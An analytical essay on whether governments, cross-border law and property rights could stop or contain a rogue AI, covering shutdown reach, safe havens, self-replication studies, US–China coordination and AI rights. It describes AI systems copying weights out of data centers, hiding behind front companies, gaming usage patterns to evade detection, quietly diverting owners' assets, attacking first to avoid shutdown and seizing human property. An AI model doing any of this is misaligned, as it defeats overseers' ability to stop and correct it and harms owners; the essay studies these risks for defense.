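Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States to see how far the nationality principle might reach. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing power. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share by value was 56 percent. Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of the total value, though this is probably too low because information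 on Chinese projects is scarce. The researchers couldn't identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects.

Combining this with Epoch AI's figures gives a rough estimate of how much of the world's AI computing power the United States could reach as either host or home state:

reach = h + b × (1 − h)

where h is the share on American soil and b is the share of foreign computing power that American companies operate. With h at 72 percent and b at 48 percent, the answer is about 85 percent. If American companies run none of the computing power in China, and 48 percent of the rest of the foreign total, it is about 81 percent. Both figures are approximate, since they mix chips with building projects and some of the projects don't exist yet.

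Even if American orders could have reached 85 percent of AI computing capacity in January 2026, chips equal to more than 2 million H100s would have been beyond their reach. An AI that had copied itself onto those chips could survive anything American officials could legally demand, and some other governments might refuse to help. Swedish police seized the servers of the Pirate Bay, a site for sharing pirated files, in May 2006, but the site was back online within about three days, using servers in the Netherlands.

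Richardson and colleagues also warn that control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and international agreements, not just on a legal claim. A host state that wanted an AI to keep running could order local staff to ignore instructions from headquarters, or take over the site and hire engineers to restart it. Either government may be able to stop the machines on its own, but keeping them off requires the host state's agreement.

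### Finding the right machines and deciding to stop them

Even a government that can shut down any data center has to know which machines to stop. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Much of it runs other services, such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements. Shutting down every AI chip would therefore mostly stop work unrelated to the rogue AI, and shutting down a single cloud site could interrupt banks and payments, as happened in the Gulf.

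Cloud companies know who pays for each machine and how much power it draws, but they often can't see what a customer is computing. A rogue AI that rented servers through a front company might look like an ordinary startup. The AI's developer could help cloud companies detect it by describing how the model normally uses chips and networks, although an AI that knew this could try to use them differently.

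Stopping a rogue AI is easiest when its developer agrees with the government. A developer that realized its AI had gone rogue could shut down the copies running on its own account within minutes, without a court order. State power matters more when the company disagrees, perhaps because it finds the evidence weak, fears losing customers to a rival, or relies on advice from the AI that officials want to stop. Its lawyers can delay a shutdown by challenging the order, and its engineers can delay it by saying, perhaps truthfully, that an abrupt shutdown would harm hospitals that use the same data center.

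Delay is dangerous because a shutdown contains the AI only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to shut down < time to escape

If an AI can copy a terabyte of weights out of a data center in 13 minutes, a court order signed within two hours comes too late. It may be easier to slow the copying than to speed up the court. If the operator limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 100 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 22 hours. The operator would have to set the limit in advance and keep it outside the AI's control, and an AI that compressed its weights could finish sooner. But a language model mostly sends text, which needs very little bandwidth, so the limit might not disrupt the company's service much.

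The government may also need the machines it would have to switch off. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, and Kahn notes that the Pentagon's cloud programs share commercial infrastructure with banks and ride-hailing apps. Zachary Kallenborn, a King's College London researcher who has studied data centers and undersea cables as choke points, told Fortune that after many conversations with senior officials he found that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way". If a president ordered Amazon to stop every copy of a model during a war, that might turn off a system the armed forces were using. The order would be easier to give if the military had a substitute from another developer, running in other buildings, and had practiced switching to it.

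## Countries that would not or could not enforce a shutdown

American shutdown orders might reach only 80 to 85 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a rogue AI could keep running elsewhere. A safe haven is a territory whose government cannot or will not act against an AI system that others want stopped. Other countries' options depend on why its government doesn't act.

Some governments would be too weak to shut down an AI. They might not control the land a data center stands on, or they might have nobody who could find the right machines. Others would profit from hosting the AI, through rent, taxes, electricity sales or bribes. A stronger state might shelter an AI because the AI designs weapons or breaks into a rival's networks. Or its leaders might believe that the AI is harmless and that the foreigners who want it stopped are trying to hold their country back.

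### Cases where the law stopped at a border

Criminal gangs run large fraud compounds in parts of Myanmar near the Thai border, where militias hold much of the land. In February 2025 Thailand stopped selling electricity, fuel and internet service to five border areas. The compounds switched to generators and satellite internet. Militias freed thousands of captive workers over the next few weeks, partly under pressure from China. In October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 satellite terminals near suspected compounds. The industry survived because online fraud needs little more than phones, laptops and people. A large data center needs far more power, so Thailand's method would probably work better against an AI running in one.

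Russia can arrest ransomware gangs, which lock their victims' files and demand payment, but it mostly leaves them alone if they avoid Russian victims. In July 2021 a gang called REvil hit up to 1,500 businesses through one American software company, and President Biden pressed President Putin to act. Russian police arrested 14 suspected members in January 2022, at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by April Russian officials said Washington had closed the two countries' channel on cybersecurity. Russian courts later convicted several of the men, mainly over stolen payment cards, but Russia handed none to the United States. The case shows that a host state can act quickly when it wants something in return, and that its help may end when relations break down.

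Police have had more success seizing ransomware gangs' servers than arresting their members. In February 2024 British, American and other police seized 34 servers in eight countries from LockBit, then the most active ransomware group. LockBit was back online within a week, but much weaker. Its alleged leader, a Russian, remains free. A year later the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian hosting firm that had served LockBit. The firm's staff were safe in Russia, but it kept servers in Amsterdam, where the network connections were good, and Dutch police took 127 of them offline.

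Another hosting firm, CyberBunker, operated from a former military bunker in western Germany and promised to host almost anything. Its customers included markets for illegal drugs. After German prosecutors built a case, hundreds of police officers raided the bunker in September 2019, and a court convicted eight people two years later.

In 2000, HavenCo's founders put servers on Sealand, a Second World War gun platform about seven miles off the English coast whose owners claim that it is an independent country. They hoped businesses would pay to keep data beyond the reach of any court, but HavenCo attracted only about a dozen customers, mostly online casinos. One founder left in 2002 after falling out with the family that owns the platform, and the company was gone by 2008 without Britain having to raid it. The business failed because the remoteness that was meant to keep it beyond the law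 also made Sealand a bad place to run computers. Network links were slow and unreliable, and fuel and supplies had to come by boat.

### How large an outlaw population could get

AI is harder to shelter than a casino's website because it needs many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett (2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs but that running it takes only a few. He puts the weights of the largest openly released models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding those weights takes at least 13 chips, or two standard eight-chip servers. The best closed models may be several times larger.

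The table shows estimates of how many copies havens of different sizes could run, assuming 20 copies per H100 equivalent. At that rate, the world's 15 million H100 equivalents would run 300 million copies, in line with Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million. Each haven's power use is calculated as its share of the 20 GW that the world's stock draws.

| Size of the haven | H100 equivalents | Power needed | Copies running | Share of the world's AI chips |
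|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers | 16 | 21 kilowatts | 320 | one in a million |
| A small data center | 5,000 | 7 MW | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| All the chips smuggled into China by 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 | 0.9 GW | 13 million | 4% |

A few houses with electric heating can draw as much power as the two servers, so nobody would find the servers from their electricity use. Drawing 7 MW takes an industrial power connection, and drawing 0.9 GW takes a large power station. So governments probably can't find every copy of an AI that has spread abroad, but they have a good chance of noticing any large group of copies. The AIs working for everyone else would heavily outnumber even 100,000 copies, provided those AIs didn't join the copies.

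A haven would also have trouble replacing its chips, half of which might fail within about seven years. A few factories make almost all advanced AI chips, and Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. A haven without its own chip industry would have to keep finding sellers willing to break the rules.

Several things could loosen these limits. The most important is a reduction in the computing power each copy needs, because the population could then grow without new chips. If better software doubled the number of copies per chip every year, the small data center in the table would have 800,000 copies after three years.

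The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slow rate, a training run that takes 100,000 GPUs today would take about 400 in five years. At the fast rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. The range is too wide for a useful forecast, but even the slow rate would eventually let a small haven train its own successor models. Barnett adds that running models able to automate AI research could itself speed up the decline.

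Openly released models cause a different problem, because no government can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, it would already be in every haven. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* notes that the United States can't control what other countries release. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, whereas a state that refuses inspections today could change its mind.

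Smuggling supplies havens with chips that don't appear in official records. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in violation of export controls. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough for the small data center in the table. The buyers in known cases are people and companies, not rogue AIs, but an unrecorded chip is hard to find, whoever uses it. Governments may also add to the untracked stock. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand and may refuse to open military data centers to inspectors.

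An AI in a haven could also rent computing power elsewhere through a front company. Governments already try to stop some human customers from renting chips abroad. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations can rent in overseas data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that cloud companies, online financial services and websites that hire freelancers use strong identity checks against rogue AIs. These checks could keep an AI in a haven from using its earnings to expand abroad, though they would not close the haven itself.

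### Evidence about rogue replication

A haven matters only if an AI can establish itself there and keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "rogue replication" for agents that copy themselves, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown until they form an unauthorized, self-sustaining population. Once the copies have spread across systems with different owners, no single organization has the authority to shut them all down. The company that first deployed the agents might still be blamed for what they did.

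The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that, as of February 2026, AI systems could not reliably complete key steps in this process, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. They also lost track of long tasks and coped badly with unexpected obstacles. This suggests that identity checks were a useful defense, at least against the models of the time.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the quality of 19 studies of dangerous abilities and tendencies. Only two covered autonomous replication, and their results conflicted, so the reviewers called the evidence "speculative". This rating reflects the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean that replication is unlikely. None of the 19 studies showed convincingly that its results would hold outside the laboratory, and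 the reviewers note that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities might itself be irresponsible.

Their review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) reports self-replication in tests, including a chain of copies across distant locations. The paper warns that people with few resources may soon be able to deliberately release self-replicating agents. It cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. The *International AI Safety Report* gives an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. At the faster rate, the tasks agents can complete would have become between five and six times longer from February to December 2026.

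Rogue deployments would probably begin inside AI companies. METR has also run a pilot assessment of that risk, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. An AI running without permission on its developer's own servers would have the best chips in the world, and would not need a haven until someone detected it. Stopping it there would spare governments the much harder job of persuading one another to act.

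None of these studies tested whether an AI could survive for months while several governments were looking for it. The evidence that AIs can copy themselves is getting stronger, but there is still very little evidence about whether they could survive. A government that wanted to keep a useful AI running could therefore find respectable reasons to doubt the danger.

### When a government gains by sheltering an AI

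Suppose copies of a rogue AI are running in two rival countries, and each government must decide whether to shut down the copies on its territory without knowing what the other will do. If a government shelters the AI, it gains 3 points of economic and military advantage and its rival loses 2. If the AI is dangerous, surviving copies in either country also do 10 points of harm to both. The numbers are invented, and the table shows what one government gets.

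| The rival's choice | Shut down, AI seems harmless | Shelter, AI seems harmless | Shut down, AI seems dangerous | Shelter, AI seems dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down | 0 | **3** | **0** | −7 |
| Shelters | −2 | **1** | −12 | **−9** |

If the AI seems harmless, a government gains by sheltering it whatever its rival does. If the AI threatens both countries, shutting it down is the better choice only for a government that expects its rival to do the same. If the rival shelters the AI, a government that shuts it down suffers the harm anyway and gets none of the advantage. Two governments that fear the AI could therefore both keep it running because neither trusts the other to shut it down.

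In general, a government does better to shelter the AI when

g > pD + s

where g is what it gains by sheltering, D is the harm it expects surviving copies to do to it, p is the chance that every other country shuts down, and s is the penalty that other countries impose for sheltering. With the numbers in the table and no penalty, the government should shut down if p is above 30 percent. That becomes demanding when many countries are involved. If ten others will each shut down with a probability of 90 percent, independently of one another, the chance that all of them do is 35 percent. With twenty others it is only 12 percent.

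If a few surviving copies do much less harm than many, each shutdown makes everyone safer, including the country that carries it out, even if others refuse. The limits on small havens make that condition fairly plausible for an AI that needs computing power to be dangerous. It is less plausible for one that could do enormous damage with a few hundred copies, for example by helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

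The formula also suggests different remedies for different havens. A country that hosts an AI for money has a modest g, so sanctions, a cut in its chip supply or a better offer might be enough. A great power that depends on the AI for its defense has a large g, and penalties may not move it. North Korea has endured severe sanctions for two decades rather than give up its nuclear weapons. Other governments have to raise D by convincing such a state's leaders that the AI threatens them too, or raise p by convincing them that everyone else will really shut down. A government that doesn't control its territory can't carry out a shutdown even if it wants one, so it needs foreign engineers and police more than incentives.

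Barnett thinks pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states. An attack on a data center in a weak country would be feasible, as Iran's strikes in the Gulf show, but an attack on one in a nuclear-armed country could start a war worse than many of the things a rogue AI might do.

Raising p is difficult because deletion is nearly impossible to prove. Barnett notes that a government might delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it to its rivals, since weights are easy to copy and hide. It could more easily disconnect known chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. But this would also stop all the harmless work those chips do, and it wouldn't reveal chips the inspectors didn't know about.

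If one country shuts down an hour before another, an AI that can copy its weights in 13 minutes has time to move to the second. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends that governments prepare to shut down in many countries at the same time, under procedures negotiated beforehand. Agreeing in advance also helps governments trust each other, because each can watch the others rehearse.

A smaller disaster might bring governments together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imagines a rogue AI that takes down critical infrastructure and kills hundreds of people. Countries delete every copy, and the shock leads them to agree on limits to AI training. The scenario is meant to explain why verification matters, and it assumes a joint shutdown that would be very hard to arrange. It is still a reasonable account of how D could rise suddenly in every country.

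### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted, so their choices matter most. American companies may also operate roughly 48 percent of the computing power elsewhere. If both governments enforced a shutdown and American companies also shut down what they operate abroad, about 9 percent of the total would be left.

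On September 20, 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed on a communication channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

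In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen the following week and, by Bessent's account, also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI.

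In the formula, a channel like this could raise both D and p. American officials could show their Chinese counterparts evidence that an AI had escaped, and each side could tell the other what it was shutting down. But neither government has promised to shut anything down. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which seems to rule out any body that could order a joint shutdown.

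The governments also have not said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. This is a serious danger with a rogue AI. If an AI that had escaped from an American company began hacking Chinese power stations, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe an American message that the US government had not ordered the attack.

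Rivalry limits how far the United States and China will cooperate on AI risk. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

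Chips are a particular source of conflict. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the September talks in New York left out export controls, which Washington tightened two days before the Shenzhen summit opened. The controls reduce the number of chips an AI sheltered in China could use, but they give China a reason to buy smuggled chips and build its own industry. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind. If China catches up, other countries will no longer be able to weaken a Chinese haven by cutting off its supply of chips.

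The channel between Washington and Beijing might also fail when it was most needed. The American and Russian cybersecurity channel, which dealt with ransomware, closed within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, although the war was unrelated to ransomware. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise close the channel between Washington and Beijing, and would make both governments less willing to switch off any AI their armed forces were using.

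## Whether law and ownership keep control in human hands

Governments need an emergency shutdown only when ordinary control has failed. The rest of the time, owners decide what their machines do, and courts enforce their right to do so. This suggests that humans could stay in charge peacefully by owning the AI systems, factories and land. They would keep the final say and live on the income from their property, however much of the work AI did, including running the economy.

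### What an owner gets

A company's owner has a claim on its income and residual control, meaning the right to decide what happens to its assets wherever no contract or law has settled it. Both rights depend on enforcement. If a manager ignores the owner, a court has to issue an order and somebody has to carry it out.

Shareholders could lose all control over a company and still receive every dividend. A share normally comes with a vote for the board, a right to information and a chance to question the managers, as Behar (2026) explains in *Trump is driving capital out of capitalism*. Behar accuses the Trump administration of stripping such rights away.

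An owner's legal right to control a company can also go unenforced. In June 2020 the board of Arm China, a joint venture of the British chip designer Arm, voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu. Wu refused to leave. He held the company's official seal, which in China works as its signature, and stayed in charge for almost two years, until local officials registered a replacement.

A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay about who would benefit from human-level AI, estimates that 99.9 percent of what capitalists have is title and the expectation that law enforcement will take their side. The commenter thinks AI could make formal ownership more secure if it reliably followed its owners' instructions without having to be persuaded. That seems right for AI that works as intended. A misaligned AI running a company would be in Wu's position, because it would hold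 the company's passwords as he held its seal.

### Managers who know more than their owners

Owners who hire managers face what economists call the principal–agent problem. The manager (the agent) may not want what the owner (the principal) wants, and the owner can't see everything the manager does. The usual remedies are bonuses tied to results, audits, and the threat of dismissal or prison.

Law and ownership give imperfect control even between humans. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that managers focus on one company full time, while an investor in an index fund owns small stakes in many and has little reason to study any of them. In practice, investors can do little more than stop the worst abuses. Beren expects owners to have even less control over AI managers, which would be smarter and faster than their owners and better at coordinating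 with one another. People could still own their shares long after losing practical control of the companies.

An AI manager's speed would make it much harder for owners to supervise. If it works 50 times as fast as a person, an owner who checks the accounts every three months leaves it the equivalent of more than twelve years between checks. Automation also removes employees who might report fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reported in 2024 that tips had exposed 43 percent of the workplace frauds it studied, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. The threat of prison would not deter an AI, although the threat of dismissal might, if it wants to keep running.

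Owners could hire AI auditors that work as fast as the AI managers they check. If an auditor had a 20 percent chance of catching a theft each year, independent of the other years, the chance of the theft going unnoticed for ten years would be 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. So even a mediocre auditor would help a great deal if its mistakes varied from year to year. It would help much less if it had the same blind spot every year, or if it was a copy of the manager and shared its aims.

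Small losses matter because they compound. Suppose AI managers divert a share d of the owners' assets each year and invest what they take at the same return. After t years, the owners' share of the total is

e^(−dt)

If that share shrinks by 2 percent a year, it halves in about 35 years. Many hedge funds openly charge investors 2 percent a year, so a loss of that size need not look like theft.

In a fast-growing economy, managers could erode the owners' share by taking a small part of the returns, without touching the original assets. If output doubles every year, as it might once robots build robots, the growth rate is about 0.69. If managers divert 5 percent of returns, the owners' share shrinks at a rate of d ≈ 0.05 × 0.69 ≈ 0.035 per year and halves in about 20 years. The halving time is the economy's doubling time divided by the fraction of returns that managers divert.

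| Economy doubles every | 1% of returns diverted | 5% diverted | 20% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2,000 years | 400 years | 100 years |
| 5 years | 500 years | 100 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 100 years | 20 years | 5 years |

The table assumes that owners reinvest everything they have left. If they spent a fifth of their returns while the AI systems spent nothing, the 20-year figure would fall to about 10 years.

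The owners might not notice their share of the economy shrinking, because they would still be getting richer. If the economy doubled every year for 20 years, it would grow about a million-fold. Owners whose share fell from all of it to half would be about 500,000 times richer than when they started, but would soon own less than half.

Beren thinks AI systems would gain wealth at human owners' expense even without theft. In a new and unpredictable industry, investors can't tell how much an AI-run business could afford to pay them, so the business keeps some of the profit they could have claimed. Beren compares human owners to the landed aristocracy, which held most of the capital and controlled politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became a minor force within 100 to 200 years. New wealth came from factories and railways, often built up from small loans, and landowners who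 understood farming couldn't judge what a factory site was worth.

The comparison is good evidence that owning today's assets doesn't guarantee owning tomorrow's. It is weaker evidence that humanity as a whole would lose out, because the industrialists who overtook the landlords could legally own property. If the law keeps AI systems from owning anything, the profits of new industries still belong on paper to some human, though perhaps not the same one as before. The formula has a similar weakness, because diverted assets compound only while the AI keeps them. Owners who found them after ten years could recover them in court, provided somebody still enforced the court's orders.

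### Which humans would own the machines

Even if humans keep ownership of all capital, most people could end up with nothing. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, starts from the fact that production has always required both capital and labor. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each one falls and the wages of the workers who use them rise. This has kept capital's share of national income in developed countries between 20 and 40 percent. Once robots can do the work, extra capital keeps its value, and capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent.

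In the model that Bond and Kremens (2023) present in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, whether capital owners end up with all national income depends on a further condition, even if machines eventually take over every task. If capital owners do end up with all of it, Bond and Kremens prefer a tax-funded basic income as a remedy.

Trammell and Patel expect enormous inequality unless governments redistribute. About 42 percent of Americans own no stocks, and the Gini coefficient for American stock ownership is well over 0.9, on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same amount) to 1 (one person owns everything). The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in housing, and a cheap house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy. The fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, so small investors can't buy into them. The rich also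 save more and earn higher returns, and other people could no longer use wages to catch up.

Such concentration would weaken ownership as a check on AI. Residual control over most of the world's machines might end up with a few thousand families, who would probably all take investment advice from the best AI available. An AI population trying to steer the economy would then have to mislead only those families.

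Taxing capital and sharing the proceeds would spread the income, but capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investments return 100 percent a year, an investor who sends all new money abroad can have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one within a year. Robot factories don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere. The tax would therefore need an international agreement, and a country that refused to join might attract enough capital to outgrow all the countries trying to punish it.

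Spreading the income would not settle who controls the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give to citizens. A universal basic income gives people money, but they can influence the companies that produce it only by voting in elections. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder that can vote at company meetings, even if the company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares and vote at those meetings directly. The proposal that gives citizens the most control would have each of them own equipment with a switch to redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. Trammell and Ho admit that this might sound cartoonish and would be dangerous if done badly.

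The switch is the only one of these arrangements that would let citizens stop a machine without waiting for a manager, a company or a court to obey them, provided the AI hadn't disabled the switch. Trammell and Ho also warn against assuming that people without such power would get nothing, since every developed country already supports many people whose work it doesn't need, especially the elderly.

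Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine that AI could do everything while property law stayed the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also considers an AI catastrophe more likely than a world of hoarded capital. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the broader complaint that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. The most important assumption here is that AI systems would keep honoring the property rights of people who couldn't force them to. Some writers have tried to defend it.

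### Why AI systems might respect property

In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need affordable goods and protection from theft, but they don't need the locals to share their values or want their labor. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, human savings could buy "a comfortable if not central place" for a long time. He is arguing that humans could keep their income and safety, and he concedes that they would lose most of their control.

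Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think current law makes conflict between humans and AI more likely. An AI system is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to switch it off or retrain it when a better one comes along. A capable AI with its own goals would expect this and have a reason to attack first. People would know that, and so have a reason to attack before the AI does. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it already expects to be shut down.

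Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the victim of a breach could not sue. But courts can enforce millions of small deals, such as trading computing time for a medicine, and an attacker would lose all future deals. They give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of everything and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 percent of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that. Trade makes peace even more attractive by increasing the total.

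This requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do them. An AI that was short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better itself, because it could put the computing time to more valuable use. The arrangement fails if the AI is short of energy, which people need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then gain by seizing the power plants and letting people starve. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a shortage of computing power is also a poor basis for long-term hopes, because an AI would work hard to make computing more efficient.

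Matthew Barnett, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, applies similar reasoning to an AI that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. Stealing is risky for an AI about as capable as a person, because people might catch it and switch it off. If it can earn money, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett would combine legal freedoms with technical controls. The freedoms would give AI systems less reason to hide what they want.

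Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that property rights could protect humans even if they did no work and had nothing to sell. He asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, worth about $1 trillion, when they could change the constitution and would win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next. When the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories after 1917, industrial output fell by 80 percent. Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason as the states to leave other people's property alone.

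In episode 48 of AXRP (2026), Daniel Filan objected to Assadi that Alaskans produce things but idle humans wouldn't, so AI systems could agree to take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that any AI may one day become obsolete when better models replace it. It would then live on its savings, as humans had, and would regret having helped establish that those who produce nothing may be robbed.

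Japan's land reform after the Second World War is closer to Filan's objection than the Bolshevik seizures are. Under American occupation, Japan forced landlords, many of whom lived on rent without working the land, to sell about a third of the country's farmland. Inflation soon made the payments almost worthless. Farming did not collapse, and investors trusted Japanese property law enough to finance decades of rapid growth. The Bolsheviks had taken factories from the people who ran them, in the middle of a civil war. A society can apparently dispossess owners who don't work without frightening everyone else, if it makes clear who will lose their property and who won't.

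### When obeying the law would stop paying

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with anyone whom a smaller group tries to dominate. The promise holds because plotting to break it is risky. Plotters need to win over most of the powerful, and anyone they approach may report them. The promise doesn't depend on kindness, so it could hold among machines too. But it becomes much weaker if everyone can see an obvious place to divide society, because each can then guess which side the others will take without asking. If no other division is as clear, members of the winning side also have less reason to fear being next.

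Few divisions are clearer than the one between humans and AI systems. Grace suggests blurring it with many kinds of robots, mixtures of human and machine, and trade and friendship between the two groups. She warns against giving them separate laws. Assadi agrees that slavery makes the division more prominent, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people.

One critic of Barnett's article thinks AI systems would solve the coordination problem anyway. If they don't care about people, all of them could gain by agreeing to take everything humans own and divide it among themselves. Barnett replies that war among rational opponents usually results from failed bargaining, so there should be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The critic accepts this but points out that the deal may amount to extortion. As the AI systems came to have less to lose from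 a war, they could offer people less and less to avoid it, and might eventually offer only a painless death.

A simple calculation shows when seizure would pay. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and taking it would destroy a fraction c of the total, through fighting, sabotage and lost confidence in property. AI systems that were sure to win would have 1 − c afterwards instead of 1 − h, so they gain if

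h > c

If a seizure would destroy 20 percent of everything, humans who own 90 percent are in danger and humans who own 10 percent are fairly safe. Slow dilution of human ownership, of the kind Beren describes, would therefore remove much of the motive for violence while it took away control. But c, the share a seizure would destroy, would probably fall as well, because AI systems that ran the police, the factories and the markets could seize human property quickly, with little damage and little doubt about who was next. Humans who own 5 percent are safe only while seizing it would destroy more than 5 percent of everything.

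Respect for law would also fail in two situations that Assadi describes. A single AI more powerful than everyone else combined would not need to reassure anyone by obeying the law. AI systems that coordinated almost perfectly would not need property law to settle their disputes. Assadi considers both unlikely because he expects AI to advance gradually and believes that even very capable agents have trouble trusting one another. The second reason is less convincing for a population made up largely of copies of a few models, which could predict one another much better than strangers can. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a general right to copy themselves for this reason, along with rights to privacy and self-improvement.

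They also answer the charge that law only reflects who has power. They argue that most judges won't enforce an AI's contract if the statute calls the AI property, even if enforcing it would be wise, and that a company won't give an outdated model a bank account unless it has to. In their model, once trade is possible, peace and mutual attack are both stable because each side wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, and law can help both expect peace. That is a good reason to change the law while people still run the courts, but it doesn't show that AI systems would obey the law after people had lost the means to enforce it.

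### Whether an AI can own anything

No American court treats an AI system as a legal person, and some states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals and features of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers.

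These bans help human owners because an AI that diverts money can't defend its claim to it in court, and the rightful owner can recover whatever is found. But the bans don't prevent an AI from controlling assets in practice, and Salib and Goldstein would add that they leave the AI with nothing to lose. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to become subjects of law in effect, whatever their formal status, and to use contracts and courts to compete and cooperate with others.

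Controlling a company could give an AI most of the legal powers that personhood would. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how someone might form a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The company could still own property and sign contracts, though no human would own or control it. Many states' laws dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, but Bayern argued that a carefully written agreement could avoid this, or that two such companies could own each other. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, think courts would refuse to allow these arrangements. Wyoming has let software manage certain companies since 2021, but those companies still need members.

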